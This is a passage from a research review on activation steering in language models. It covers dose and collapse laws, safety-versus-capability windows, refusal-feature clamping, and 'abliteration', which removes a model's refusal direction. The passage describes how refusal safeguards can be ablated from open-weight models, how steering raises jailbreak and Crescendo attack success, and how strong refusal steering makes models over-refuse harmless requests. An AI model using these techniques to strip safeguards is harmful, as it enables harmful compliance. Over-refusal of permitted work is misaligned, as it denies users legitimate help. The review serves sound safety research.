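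For example, if r has length 100 and v has length 2, the budget is 50. A dose of 25 then gives an alignment of 0.45, 50 gives 0.71 and 100 gives 0.89. Alignment never reaches 1. Liu measures dose by alignment because normalisation discards length and leaves only direction. The formula matched measurements in six models to two decimal places, which confirms the geometry but not yet the claim about control.

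To find where collapse happens, Liu raised the dose on 24 random neurons in each model until fewer than 30% of the adjacent word pairs in the output were distinct. The relative dose at that point, called the collapse coefficient, averaged between 1.37 and 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models, but only 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. The same triangle formula converts these coefficients into ceilings.

| Event | Relative dose g | Alignment |
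|---|---|---|
| Language or arithmetic switch | about 0.31 | about 0.30 |
| Change in refusal | about 0.50 | about 0.45 |
| Collapse, coefficient of 1.4 (typical of Qwen and Llama) | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| Collapse, Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 |

With a coefficient of 1.4, the highest coherent dose is about 4.5 times the dose that triggers a language or arithmetic switch, and 2.8 times the dose that changes refusal. Gemma collapses at about the dose where those switches would begin, which is well below the dose that would change refusal. The trigger values for the switches come from Qwen and Llama models, so applying them to Gemma is an extrapolation.

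Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to the fact that almost all of its activations' length lies along one dimension, so a push that is small relative to the whole activation can be large relative to the other dimensions. But Phi-3.5's activations are also fairly concentrated, and it collapses at a normal 1.38. Across eight models, the link between concentration and collapse was not statistically significant.

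Two harmless changes in behavior illustrate the law. As Liu strengthened an intervention on one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept adding the numbers in simple sums until alignment reached about 0.3, then multiplied them instead. Its output began to break down at about 0.75. In Qwen3-4B, another neuron switched the output from English to Chinese at 0.32, and the text collapsed at 0.84.

The trigger also depends on how much text the model writes. The switch to multiplication never appeared within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses, and raising the strength did not make it appear sooner. The switch to Chinese took 96 tokens to appear at an alignment of 0.20 but only one token at 0.28. A test that allows only short answers would therefore place the lower edge of the window too high or miss the effect.

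#### How well does the law predict?

Liu tested the law on 15 neurons not used to develop it, and recorded the predictions before dosing them. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. An error of 0.14 matters little when the trigger is at 0.45 and the ceiling at 0.81, but it could reverse the conclusion about Gemma's language switches.

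The predictions of whether a window existed were right for 11 of the 15 neurons. Ten neurons had a window, so always guessing "open" would have been right for 10. The Wilson interval for 11 out of 15 runs from 48% to 89%, which includes the 67% that this guess achieves. The test gives almost no evidence that the law distinguishes open windows from closed ones. Liu accepts that the predictions barely beat the baseline and treats the ceiling error as the real result.

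A deeper objection is that the law may be true by definition. Coherent control means that the behaviour changes while the output is still coherent, which is the same as saying that the trigger comes before the collapse. Liu acknowledges this objection but replies that the law has content because both edges, the trigger and the ceiling, are fixed before the experiment. Liu derives the ceiling from the weights, one ordinary run of the model and a correction for the model family, and the trigger from the type of behaviour and the length of the output.

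The reply works much better for the ceiling than for the trigger. Liu has no way to calculate a trigger from the weights, and an attempt to predict it from the model's response to small doses failed. The criteria for refuting the law, which were fixed in advance, are also lenient. Liu had predicted open windows for two neurons near the end of Qwen models, but neither changed the behaviour at any coherent dose. The criteria count such a case as a window closed for another reason, not as evidence against the law.

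So the law roughly predicts the strength at which output collapses, but is much less reliable for the strength at which the effect begins. Collapse is also a late sign of harm, closer to LD50 than to TD50, and the law doesn't predict the smaller capability losses that come before it.

### Direction and length

Liu's calculation reduces the dose to one number, the alignment. Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

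To find where the model holds the concept, they first trained simple classifiers to detect it from the full activations, from activations rescaled to length one, and from the length alone. The first two did about equally well, and the third did little better than guessing. The model therefore holds concepts of this type in the direction of its activations.

Next, the researchers steered the models while controlling direction and length separately. They rotated each activation to a chosen alignment with the concept, then scaled its length. At an alignment of 0.7, increasing the length by 20% lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, where higher perplexity means the model predicts ordinary text less well. The effect on the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested. Two interventions with nearly the same benefit can therefore do very different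 amounts of damage.

Their proposed reason is that when an activation is strongly rotated toward a concept, less of its length is left to represent everything else. If its length stays fixed and its alignment with the concept is 0.7, the part at right angles to the concept is only 71% of the total length. Lengthening the whole activation by 20% brings that part to 86% of the original total. Ordinary additive steering leaves that part unchanged and lengthens the whole activation, by about 40% at this alignment if it started at right angles to the concept.

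An account based on alignment alone does not easily explain why length should matter if the next layer discards it. One possible explanation is that each later layer adds its output to the activation before normalisation, and the same addition changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. But the evidence on length is mixed. When Aparin and Gaintseva applied ordinary steering at a fixed strength and then rescaled the activations to their original length, the models behaved much as they did without rescaling. They also steered at only one layer in each model and tried only four length factors.

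### Overdose or entanglement?

Even a moderate push could do damage if other skills use the same direction. Models are thought to represent more features than their activations have dimensions. *Angular Steering* (2025) cites the superposition hypothesis, under which features lie in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If the direction for some mathematical skill has a cosine of 0.1 with the steering direction, a push of length 50 also moves the activation by 5 along the mathematical direction. Later layers may also use one direction for several purposes, which could make the overlap much larger. In unlearning, a similar overlap between the forget set and the retain set can put a lower bound on the damage from forgetting.

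The difference matters in practice. A user can reduce an overdose by lowering the strength or by keeping the activation closer to its normal range. Entanglement calls for a different direction or a different method, and if the shared part is what produces the safety effect, no adjustment will separate the two. Damage grows with strength under both explanations, so a single damage curve can't decide between them. Four other tests could:

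| Test | If overdose is the cause | If entanglement is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Push equally hard in an unrelated direction | Similar damage | Less damage, or damage to other skills |
| Use very small doses | Damage grows with the square of strength | Damage can grow in proportion to strength |
| Compare many skills | Most decline together | Those that share the direction decline first |
| Remove the overlap with a damaged skill, keeping the push equally long | Damage stays | Damage falls |

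O'Brien and colleagues ran a test of the first kind when, as a control, they clamped a philosophy feature instead of the refusal feature. The small-dose test is harder to run because the losses would be a point or less, and measuring them would take thousands of questions.

*How Far Can You Steer?* has the most direct evidence so far, from four models and seven behaviours. Its author, Deepanshu Raj, found that the rise in loss on Wikipedia text closely followed the relative dose, which is the size of the push relative to the activation, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Raj also ran 1,176 tests that steered one behaviour and measured another, all at a relative dose of 0.20. The cosine between the two behaviours' directions predicted the side effect only weakly, with a correlation of 0.29. When Raj ignored the signs of both, the correlation was 0.04.

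These results favour overdose, but not decisively. Entanglement would also make loss grow with dose, because more strength means more spillover into shared directions. The cosines measure overlap among behaviours such as flattery and refusal, not between those behaviours and skills such as mathematics. They also measure overlap only at the steered layer, and later layers could mix directions that start out separate.

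Raj compared the learned directions with random ones of equal length, 20 for each of 109 steering settings. The learned directions shifted the probability of the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the random ones by almost nothing, which shows that the effect on behaviour depends on direction. But Raj didn't run MMLU or any other capability test with the random directions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the damage also depends on direction.

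Even with capability scores, comparing directions at equal length may not be fair. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), later layers turn small pushes along certain "sharp" directions into especially large changes in output, causing unintended shifts in behaviour that vary with the input. Sharpness corresponds to Var(M) in the small-dose formula, so if one direction has twice the variance of another, the same strength does twice the damage, even if neither direction is related to a particular skill. A random direction might do less harm than a learned one simply because it is less sharp.

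A better control would match sharpness as well as length. Raj came close by adjusting random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned directions did. These also left the target behaviour almost unchanged. If learned directions still reduced mathematics performance more than random ones matched in this way, that would be good evidence for entanglement.

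## Does steering a model towards safer behaviour leave a usable window?

In 2024, two groups measured the effect of steering and the damage it did to capability at different strengths. One found a range of strengths that did little damage, and the other found heavy damage at the strengths that worked.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics. It tested nine strengths from −20 to 20, with negative values pushing against the feature. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, followed a similar pattern. When asked to finish a sentence about a nurse, the model no longer did so at a strength of 12 and instead talked about women in elementary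 teaching.

Inside the range, the benefits were modest. At a strength of 5, a feature for "multiple perspectives" lowered the overall score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by about 3%, with larger falls for age (17%) and disability (7%). A bigger overall reduction from this feature would require a strength above 5, where accuracy drops.

Some side effects also appeared inside the range from −5 to 5. As Anthropic moved a "gender bias awareness" feature from the bottom of the range to the top, gender bias rose by 10% and age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased it by only 3.9%. These effects were barely visible in MMLU scores. The range is therefore safe only for the two kinds of knowledge that Anthropic tested. Anthropic chose it from the shape of the curves, without a fixed damage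 limit. It also estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, which made small losses hard to see.

### The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The Phi-3 Mini experiment tested a more direct safety effect, refusal. To find a feature to steer, O'Brien and colleagues asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They tested candidate features, clamped at a value of 12, on 250 WildGuard prompts and chose the one that raised refusal most consistently.

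The table compares two clamp values against two baselines, no intervention and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, here to consider safety before answering. Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| | No intervention | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
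| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Both clamp values, 10 and 12, lower the MMLU score by more than the five-point limit. After correcting for guessing, the model keeps 77% of its original score at 10 and 25% at 12, so both values also fail a requirement to keep 80%. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that the steered model had become much more likely to answer C, whatever the question. Scores fell in every broad category of MMLU subjects, including harmless ones such as mathematics.

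A clamp value below 10 might stay within the limit, but it may add little refusal, because in early trials the output mostly began to change only above 10. However, the 32-point rise in refusal at 10 suggests that the effect starts somewhat earlier, so ruling out a narrow window would require a finer sweep between 5 and 10. Even if such a window exists, the user would have to accept more refusals of harmless requests. At 10, refusal of safe WildGuard prompts had already risen by about 35 points, slightly more than refusal of unsafe ones.

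O'Brien and colleagues found the same trade-off in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%. Refusal of safe prompts rose from 3.1% to 11.9%, a much smaller increase than in Phi-3 Mini. But MMLU fell by 8.9 points and GSM8K by 18.2, so this setting also fails a five-point limit. They report only this strength for Llama.

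As a control, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini. This reduced benchmark scores as much as clamping the refusal feature did, and more at some settings. The model brought philosophy into unrelated answers and invented facts, including that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers conclude that the damage reflects a weakness of feature steering in general, which fits the overdose explanation better than entanglement between refusal and other skills. The comparison is rough because equal clamp values on two features may not disturb the model equally.

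### An automatic tool at its default strength

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that lets users steer a model without searching for features by hand. The user describes a behaviour in words. Auto Steer generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. The researchers used it to steer two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or persuasive, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning.

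Auto Steer lowered accuracy from 64% to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model. When the researchers put the requested behaviour in the prompt instead, the models scored 66% and 87%. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting, because answers without the required answer tag counted as wrong. Auto Steer also lowered the smaller model's average coherence rating, as judged by another language model on a five-point scale, from 4.6 to 2.2.

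Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. The smaller model scored 61% with Auto Steer set to "concise", but only 25% with it set to "educational", no better than guessing. The worst losses mostly came with behaviours the model doesn't normally show when answering exam questions, such as humour and emotion.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. It protected accuracy but often had little effect on behaviour. Auto Steer raised the average behaviour score by about half a point on a five-point scale in both models, while prompting raised it by 0.2 points in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger. A user who requires a minimum improvement in behaviour might therefore reject prompting as too weak and Auto Steer as too damaging.

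Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so their experiment doesn't show whether it has a usable window. The experiment is also indirect evidence about safety, because none of the 14 behaviours was refusal or harmlessness, and the ones they class as relevant to safety include being misleading, which a developer would want to reduce. The results do show that a vendor's default setting can cause damage well beyond any reasonable limit.

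### More selective steering

Three other papers from 2026 report much smaller losses. Their methods use the model's activations to determine whether to steer, and they leave many prompts or tokens unsteered.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) steered three reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They computed a direction for each of 20 safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. Each direction runs from the average activation on unsafe examples to the average on safe ones, and they added it only when the prompt's activation was closer to the unsafe average. Two other language models then scored the reasoning and the final answer against every principle.

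The best result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Unsafe final answers fell from 360 to 203 on about 2,000 prompts from the same sources as the training prompts, and from 632 to 348 on about 2,000 prompts from new sources. Unsafe reasoning fell by similar proportions. Average accuracy across three capability tests dropped by only 1.8 points.

That average includes a 3.6-point gain on GSM8K, which partly offsets losses of 4.0 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 4.9 on MMLU. The model would just meet a five-point limit on losses in each test, with almost no room for sampling error. After correction for guessing, it kept about 84% of its MMLU score, compared with the 97.7% of average accuracy that Li and colleagues report. About 17% of its answers to prompts from new sources were still unsafe, so a user with a strict efficacy floor would reject this setting anyway.

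The other two models did worse. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 15.2 points on BBH, while its unsafe answers fell by less than a fifth. MiMo-7B lost 13.3 points on GSM8K and 8.2 on MMLU, where it ended at 21.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues also varied the strength in two models, but with only 20 prompts per setting. A strength of 2.0 worked best in both. Lower strengths had little or no effect, and 2.5 gave a smaller gain. This suggests a narrow effective range, but they ran no capability tests, so the results can't show where capability damage begins.

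#### Specialised models

Training a model for a special purpose can weaken its earlier safety training. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) introduced CREST to repair this in models for coding, mathematics and medicine. CREST takes a safety direction from a general-purpose Llama model and converts it into the specialised model's activation space. The specialised model then writes up to 15 tokens. If their activations look unsafe, CREST steers only the next 50 tokens.

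At the chosen strength of 1.2, the coding model wrote insecure code in 14% of cases, down from 18%. The mathematics model's rate of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%, and the medical model's stayed at 99%. Capability scores changed by no more than one point.

For the coding model, Gan and colleagues also report what happened at other strengths:

- At 0.8, the insecure rate was 17%.
- At 1.2, it was 14%, with no measured loss on HumanEval, a test of programming.
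- At 1.6, it was 10%, with a loss of three points on HumanEval.

A user with a five-point limit on capability loss might choose a strength of 1.6, but the test is too small to confirm that the loss stays within that limit. Gan and colleagues used only 114 HumanEval problems, of which the unsteered model solved about 26, so the 95% margin on its score is nearly eight points either way. Even a three-point loss is about an eighth of the unsteered model's score. Stronger steering didn't help for mathematics, where the safe-response rate was 95%, 96% and 94% at the same three strengths.

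#### A sweep with quality limits

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full window test. It sorted a model's activations into 800 recurring patterns and marked a pattern as harmful if it appeared more often than average in harmful answers. When a token's activation matches a harmful pattern, TRACE rotates the activation in the direction from that pattern to a nearby benign one, without changing the activation's length. The strength, from 0 to 1, sets how far the activation turns.

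Garg and colleagues tested four strengths on three models, using prompts from two safety benchmarks, WildGuard and S-Eval. They set four limits on damage. On average, more than half of the three-word sequences in an answer had to be distinct, and the steered text could not be much less likely under the unsteered model than that model's own text. TRACE could edit at most 90% of tokens. No more than 20 of 200 originally safe answers could newly fail a basic check of text quality.

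The next table gives the highest tested strength that meets all four of the limits above, and the strength the researchers used. The percentages are the share of answers that were still harmful after steering, on prompts that had produced harmful answers before it.

| Model and prompts | Highest strength within all limits | Still harmful | Strength used | Still harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.75 | 30% | 0.75 | 30% |
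| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 0.25 | 78.5% | 0.5 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 0.75 | 11.5% | 0.75 | 11.5% |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 0.25 | 76.5% | 0.5 | 37% |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 0.25 | 63% | 0.5 | 18% |

If the user wants no more than 30% of these answers to remain harmful, three of the six combinations have a usable window. In the other three, only the weakest setting meets every limit, and it leaves most of the answers harmful. Garg and colleagues kept 0.5 as a default for those three, even though it missed a limit in each.

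The limits are also lenient. An answer in which almost half of the three-word sequences are repeats would pass, and none of the four checks requires a correct answer. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall in harmful answers may come from degraded text. Their results therefore show that a window exists for readable output in some cases, but not whether one exists for capability.

### Is steering better than a prompt?

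A safety instruction in the prompt takes almost no effort to try, so steering is only worth using if it works better. In Phi-3 Mini, O'Brien and colleagues raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 90.7% with the clamp at 10, compared with only 69.5% with a system prompt. Against the multi-turn attack, however, the prompt worked slightly better than the clamp at 12, and it lowered MMLU by less than a point.

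The prompt also made the model refuse 55% of XSTest's safe prompts, more than at either clamp value. If the damage limits cover refusal of harmless requests as well as MMLU, the prompt could exceed them too.

Prompts can also affect unrelated topics. In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024), researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet five descriptions of a person's views on abortion. Depending on the description, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. A "generally anti-abortion" description produced more anti-abortion answers than a "strongly" worded one (83% against 68%). Stronger wording therefore doesn't reliably increase the effect, whereas a steering coefficient can at least be changed in small steps.

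The best evidence for steering comes from TRACE. Garg and colleagues compared it with Self-Reminder, a prompt that asks the model to respond responsibly. On the final test prompts, TRACE left fewer harmful answers than the reminder in four of the six combinations, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. In two of those four, both with S-Eval prompts, TRACE also met all of its quality limits. For Llama, for example, 11% of answers remained harmful with TRACE and 45% with the reminder, and neither changed the refusal rate much on prompts that had previously received safe answers.

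Garg and colleagues also tried adding a refusal direction to every prompt. This eliminated harmful answers but made the models refuse 93% to 100% of the prompts that had received safe answers. Not all of those refusals are damage, because a harmful request can also receive a safe answer. Llama had already refused 85% of this group on S-Eval without steering, so many of the requests were probably harmful and correctly refused.

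Neither Li and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues compare their methods with a safety prompt in their main results. Their methods clearly work better than no intervention, but a sentence or two of instructions might have achieved some of the same gains.

### What separates the good results from the bad?

One difference is how much the intervention reduced unsafe output. The table below compares that reduction with the largest loss on any capability test. O'Brien and colleagues measured unsafe prompts that the model didn't refuse, Li and colleagues measured unsafe final answers, and Gan and colleagues measured insecure code. Because these measures differ, only large differences between rows mean much.

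| Intervention | Reduction in unsafe output | Largest capability loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, Phi-3 Mini | 27% | 0.8 (MMLU) |
| Clamp at 10, Phi-3 Mini | 78% | 12.5 (GSM8K) |
| Clamp at 12, Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 46.9 (GSM8K) |
| Clamp at 2.5, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 18.2 (GSM8K) |
| 20 directions, DeepSeek 1.5B | 17–20% | 15.2 (BBH) |
| 20 directions, DeepSeek 7B | 44–45% | 4.9 (MMLU) |
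| 20 directions, MiMo-7B | 24–48% | 13.3 (GSM8K) |
| CREST at 1.2, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | None (HumanEval) |
| CREST at 1.6, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44% | 3 (HumanEval) |

Every intervention that removed at least half of the unsafe output lost at least 12 points on some test, and those that stayed within five points all removed less than half. The newer methods look much less damaging than the clamps partly because they removed less unsafe output.

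Dose can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues used the same method and nominal strength on all three models, but the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost a lot of capability for a small gain. This is the clearest evidence that the model itself matters. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which tested five steering methods on two models and 17 datasets, also found that success depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour. Poor combinations strongly affected other behaviours. The tests for side effects covered flattery, moral judgement and political views, as well as reasoning. For harmful requests, though, Siu and colleagues steered the models towards compliance, so their results don't directly measure the side effects of making a model safer.

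The evidence on how steering direction affects capability is weaker. Auto Steer's losses varied widely between behaviours, but it also used different features and values for each one, so the effects of direction and dose can't be separated. The philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini shows that steering in a direction unrelated to safety can damage capability just as much as steering in a safety-related one.

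The damage to capability appears to depend heavily on which prompts a method steers. O'Brien and colleagues held their feature high on every prompt, safe or not, whereas CREST steers only prompts that it flags as unsafe. When Gan and colleagues lowered the flagging threshold to 0.2 so that CREST flagged too many prompts, the coding model's HumanEval score fell from about 23% to 5%. CREST's steering is very damaging when applied to ordinary programming problems, so the method preserves capability only if it leaves them alone.

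The number of steered tokens also matters. Li and colleagues push only once, at the last layer, as the model finishes reading the prompt. At a strength of 2.0, their push for one safety principle is twice as long as the activation. In Liu's single-neuron experiments, a continuing push of about 1.4 times the activation's length was enough to make Qwen models collapse. When Li and colleagues continued steering over the first eight generated tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model produced repetitive or irrelevant text.

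The choice of tests also affects how good the results look. Both of O'Brien and colleagues' models lost more on GSM8K than on MMLU, so reporting only MMLU would have understated the damage from clamping. Of the studies discussed here, only theirs measured refusal of unsafe prompts, refusal of safe prompts and general capability over a range of strengths. It used a small autoencoder and always-on steering, so its poor result may not apply to newer methods. But Li and colleagues measured capability at only one strength and did not count refusals of harmless requests, while Garg and colleagues varied the strength but did not test knowledge or reasoning. Without those measurements, nobody can yet draw a complete window for the methods with the most promising results.

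## What else changes when refusal is turned down?

Some researchers remove refusal from language models because this is a direct way to learn how it works inside the model and shows how easily a safeguard can break. Others weaken it to reduce over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

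In all these cases efficacy means less refusal, so the value of a wide usable window depends on the aim. It helps a developer who wants to fix over-refusal, but it is a problem for a company that publishes a model's weights and relies on refusal as a safeguard, because other people could remove the safeguard and keep an otherwise capable model.

### How much capability does removal cost?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed, based on experiments with 13 chat models, that a single direction controls refusal. After they removed that direction, most of the models scored about as well as before on general benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family. ARC is a set of school science questions.

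| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

All five models would stay well within a five-point limit on every test, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell in all five. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. If that explains the drop, the intended weakening of refusal also affected questions where caution had helped the models answer correctly.

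Removing refusal completely tests only one intervention strength. Testing several would show whether truthfulness declines steadily or only near complete removal, and how much over-refusal disappears before the model starts to comply with harmful requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports one such test, in which TruthfulQA scores fell significantly as ablation increased but GSM8K scores did not.

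Turning refusal down only partway may still reduce justified refusals along with needless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions in three models for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The directions differed, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet steering towards refusal along any of them increased refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, so they seemed to act as a single control.

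Joad and colleagues' evidence on reducing refusal is less consistent. They report that removing the safety direction brought over-refusal close to zero and that safety refusals also collapsed. But on a pool of prompts drawn from all 11 kinds, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. Other directions must therefore contribute to refusal, so removing one direction completely does not always eliminate it. If refusal of harmful and harmless requests does fall together, any reduction in over-refusal comes with some loss of safety.

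### Decisions that involve no refusal

Benchmarks such as MMLU measure whether a model gets answers right, so they don't show whether it has become more optimistic or less cautious on questions with no reliably right answer. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for these changes in models with the refusal direction removed, popularly called "abliterated" models.

Fafuła used a simulated investment fund in which the model played a research director who had to bet each week on whether a company's share price would rise or fall. The model received reports from several analysts and the transcript of a debate, then gave its decision, its confidence and a one-sentence argument against its own choice. Fafuła collected five answers for each of 60 Warsaw-listed companies in each of 18 weeks. He did this with the original and abliterated versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, which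 gave 21,600 decisions in total.

Both versions of each model saw the same material. The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, and none of the four versions predicted the market better than chance. Any consistent difference between versions therefore came from inclination, not skill or willingness to answer.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
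| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.7 to 2.7 | 3.5 to 1.3 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words of self-criticism | 0.8 to 2.2 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The shift towards optimism is the strongest result. Fafuła preregistered it, recording the prediction before he collected the data. The 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and from 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, even though he treated the 18 weeks, rather than the thousands of decisions, as the independent observations. The shift appeared in both rising and falling markets.

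His other two predictions had weaker support. He expected abliteration to reduce the share of decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or lower, but almost no decisions fell that low in any version. He also expected it to reduce expressions of doubt, but he chose which words to count only after the run, so he treats that result as exploratory. How often a model used those words also depended little on how firmly it decided. All four versions gave the same answer to repeated questions more than 90% of the time.

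Fafuła had to discard one whole run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled its instructions. He repeated all 5,400 decisions with the correct template. Otherwise, he could have mistaken a formatting fault for an effect of removing refusal.

#### Is it just disinhibition?

Fafuła gives two reasons for rejecting the explanation that abliteration released the models from caution learned in safety training. The original models never refused the task, so refusal was not holding back their real opinion. Removing that caution should also have made both models more confident, but Gemma became less confident.

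Neither argument is conclusive. Safety training could teach a model to hedge even on tasks it never refuses, and the refusal direction could encode some of that caution. Removing that direction would then produce more optimistic bets and fewer words of doubt, as happened in both models. Confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma, but Qwen's rise was about 14 times as large as Gemma's fall. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16% to 30%, which is harder to dismiss, although Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

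Fafuła had no control that removed an unrelated direction from the models. Such a control could help show whether they became more optimistic because they lost refusal or because their weights were edited at all. Both abliterated models also came from one supplier, which has not fully published its procedure, and he tested them on one task in one language, Polish.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does include this control, for a different side effect. The researchers added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The original Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of these trials, compared with 63.8% for the version without the refusal direction. False alarms, in trials with no injection, rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a comparison across five models, removing a random direction of matching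 size mostly brought no improvement.

This dependence on direction suggests that the cause is entanglement rather than overdose. The researchers propose that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial hides their ability to detect the injection. If so, refusal training can suppress answers to harmless questions, which weakens Fafuła's first argument against disinhibition.

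The comparison across models also used a minimum effective dose of ablation. This is a better starting point than complete removal, but the researchers judged each dose on only ten harmful prompts.

### Reducing over-refusal can weaken safety

For a developer who wants fewer needless refusals, the most important damage may be to safety itself. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this with five methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They divide specificity, meaning how far an intervention changes only its target, into three parts:

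- **General specificity:** does the model keep its fluency and its scores on MMLU and GSM8K?
- **Control specificity:** does it still refuse plainly harmful requests?
- **Robust specificity:** does it still refuse them when the prompt includes jailbreak text?

The next table gives each model's score before steering and then the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points. The last two columns show the share of harmful prompts that received a safe answer.

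| Model | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU | Safe answers, plain prompts | Safe answers, with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84%, +4 to +10 | 55%, −8 to +3 | 97%, −10 to +1 | 55%, −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84%, +4 to +10 | 62%, −29 to −1 | 88%, −3 to +5 | 60%, −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68%, +16 to +32 | 49%, −8 to +2 | 95%, −8 to +1 | 92%, −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63%, +9 to +18 | 29%, −1 to 0 | 92%, +4 | 60%, −16 to −10 |

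All 20 combinations of model and method reduced over-refusal on this test but made the model easier to jailbreak. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most damaging method cut safe answers to jailbreak prompts from 55% to 25%. Goyal and Daumé paired each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak texts, so their 2,500 test cases are not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in safe answers in all 20 combinations.

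A five-point limit on MMLU and GSM8K losses would allow 16 of the 20 combinations. The same limit on loss of safety against jailbreaks would allow only one, which lost 29 points on MMLU, so no combination would meet both limits. The off-target damage here is to safety, and the capability benchmarks do not reveal it. Most of the combinations also reduced refusal of plainly harmful requests only slightly, so adding that test would not have been enough either.

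The benchmarks also have weaknesses. Gemma-2-2B scored close to guessing on MMLU and zero on GSM8K before steering, so its scores could hardly fall. Goyal and Daumé count losses of seven and eight points on MMLU in Llama-3.1-8B as statistically insignificant, but both would exceed a five-point limit.

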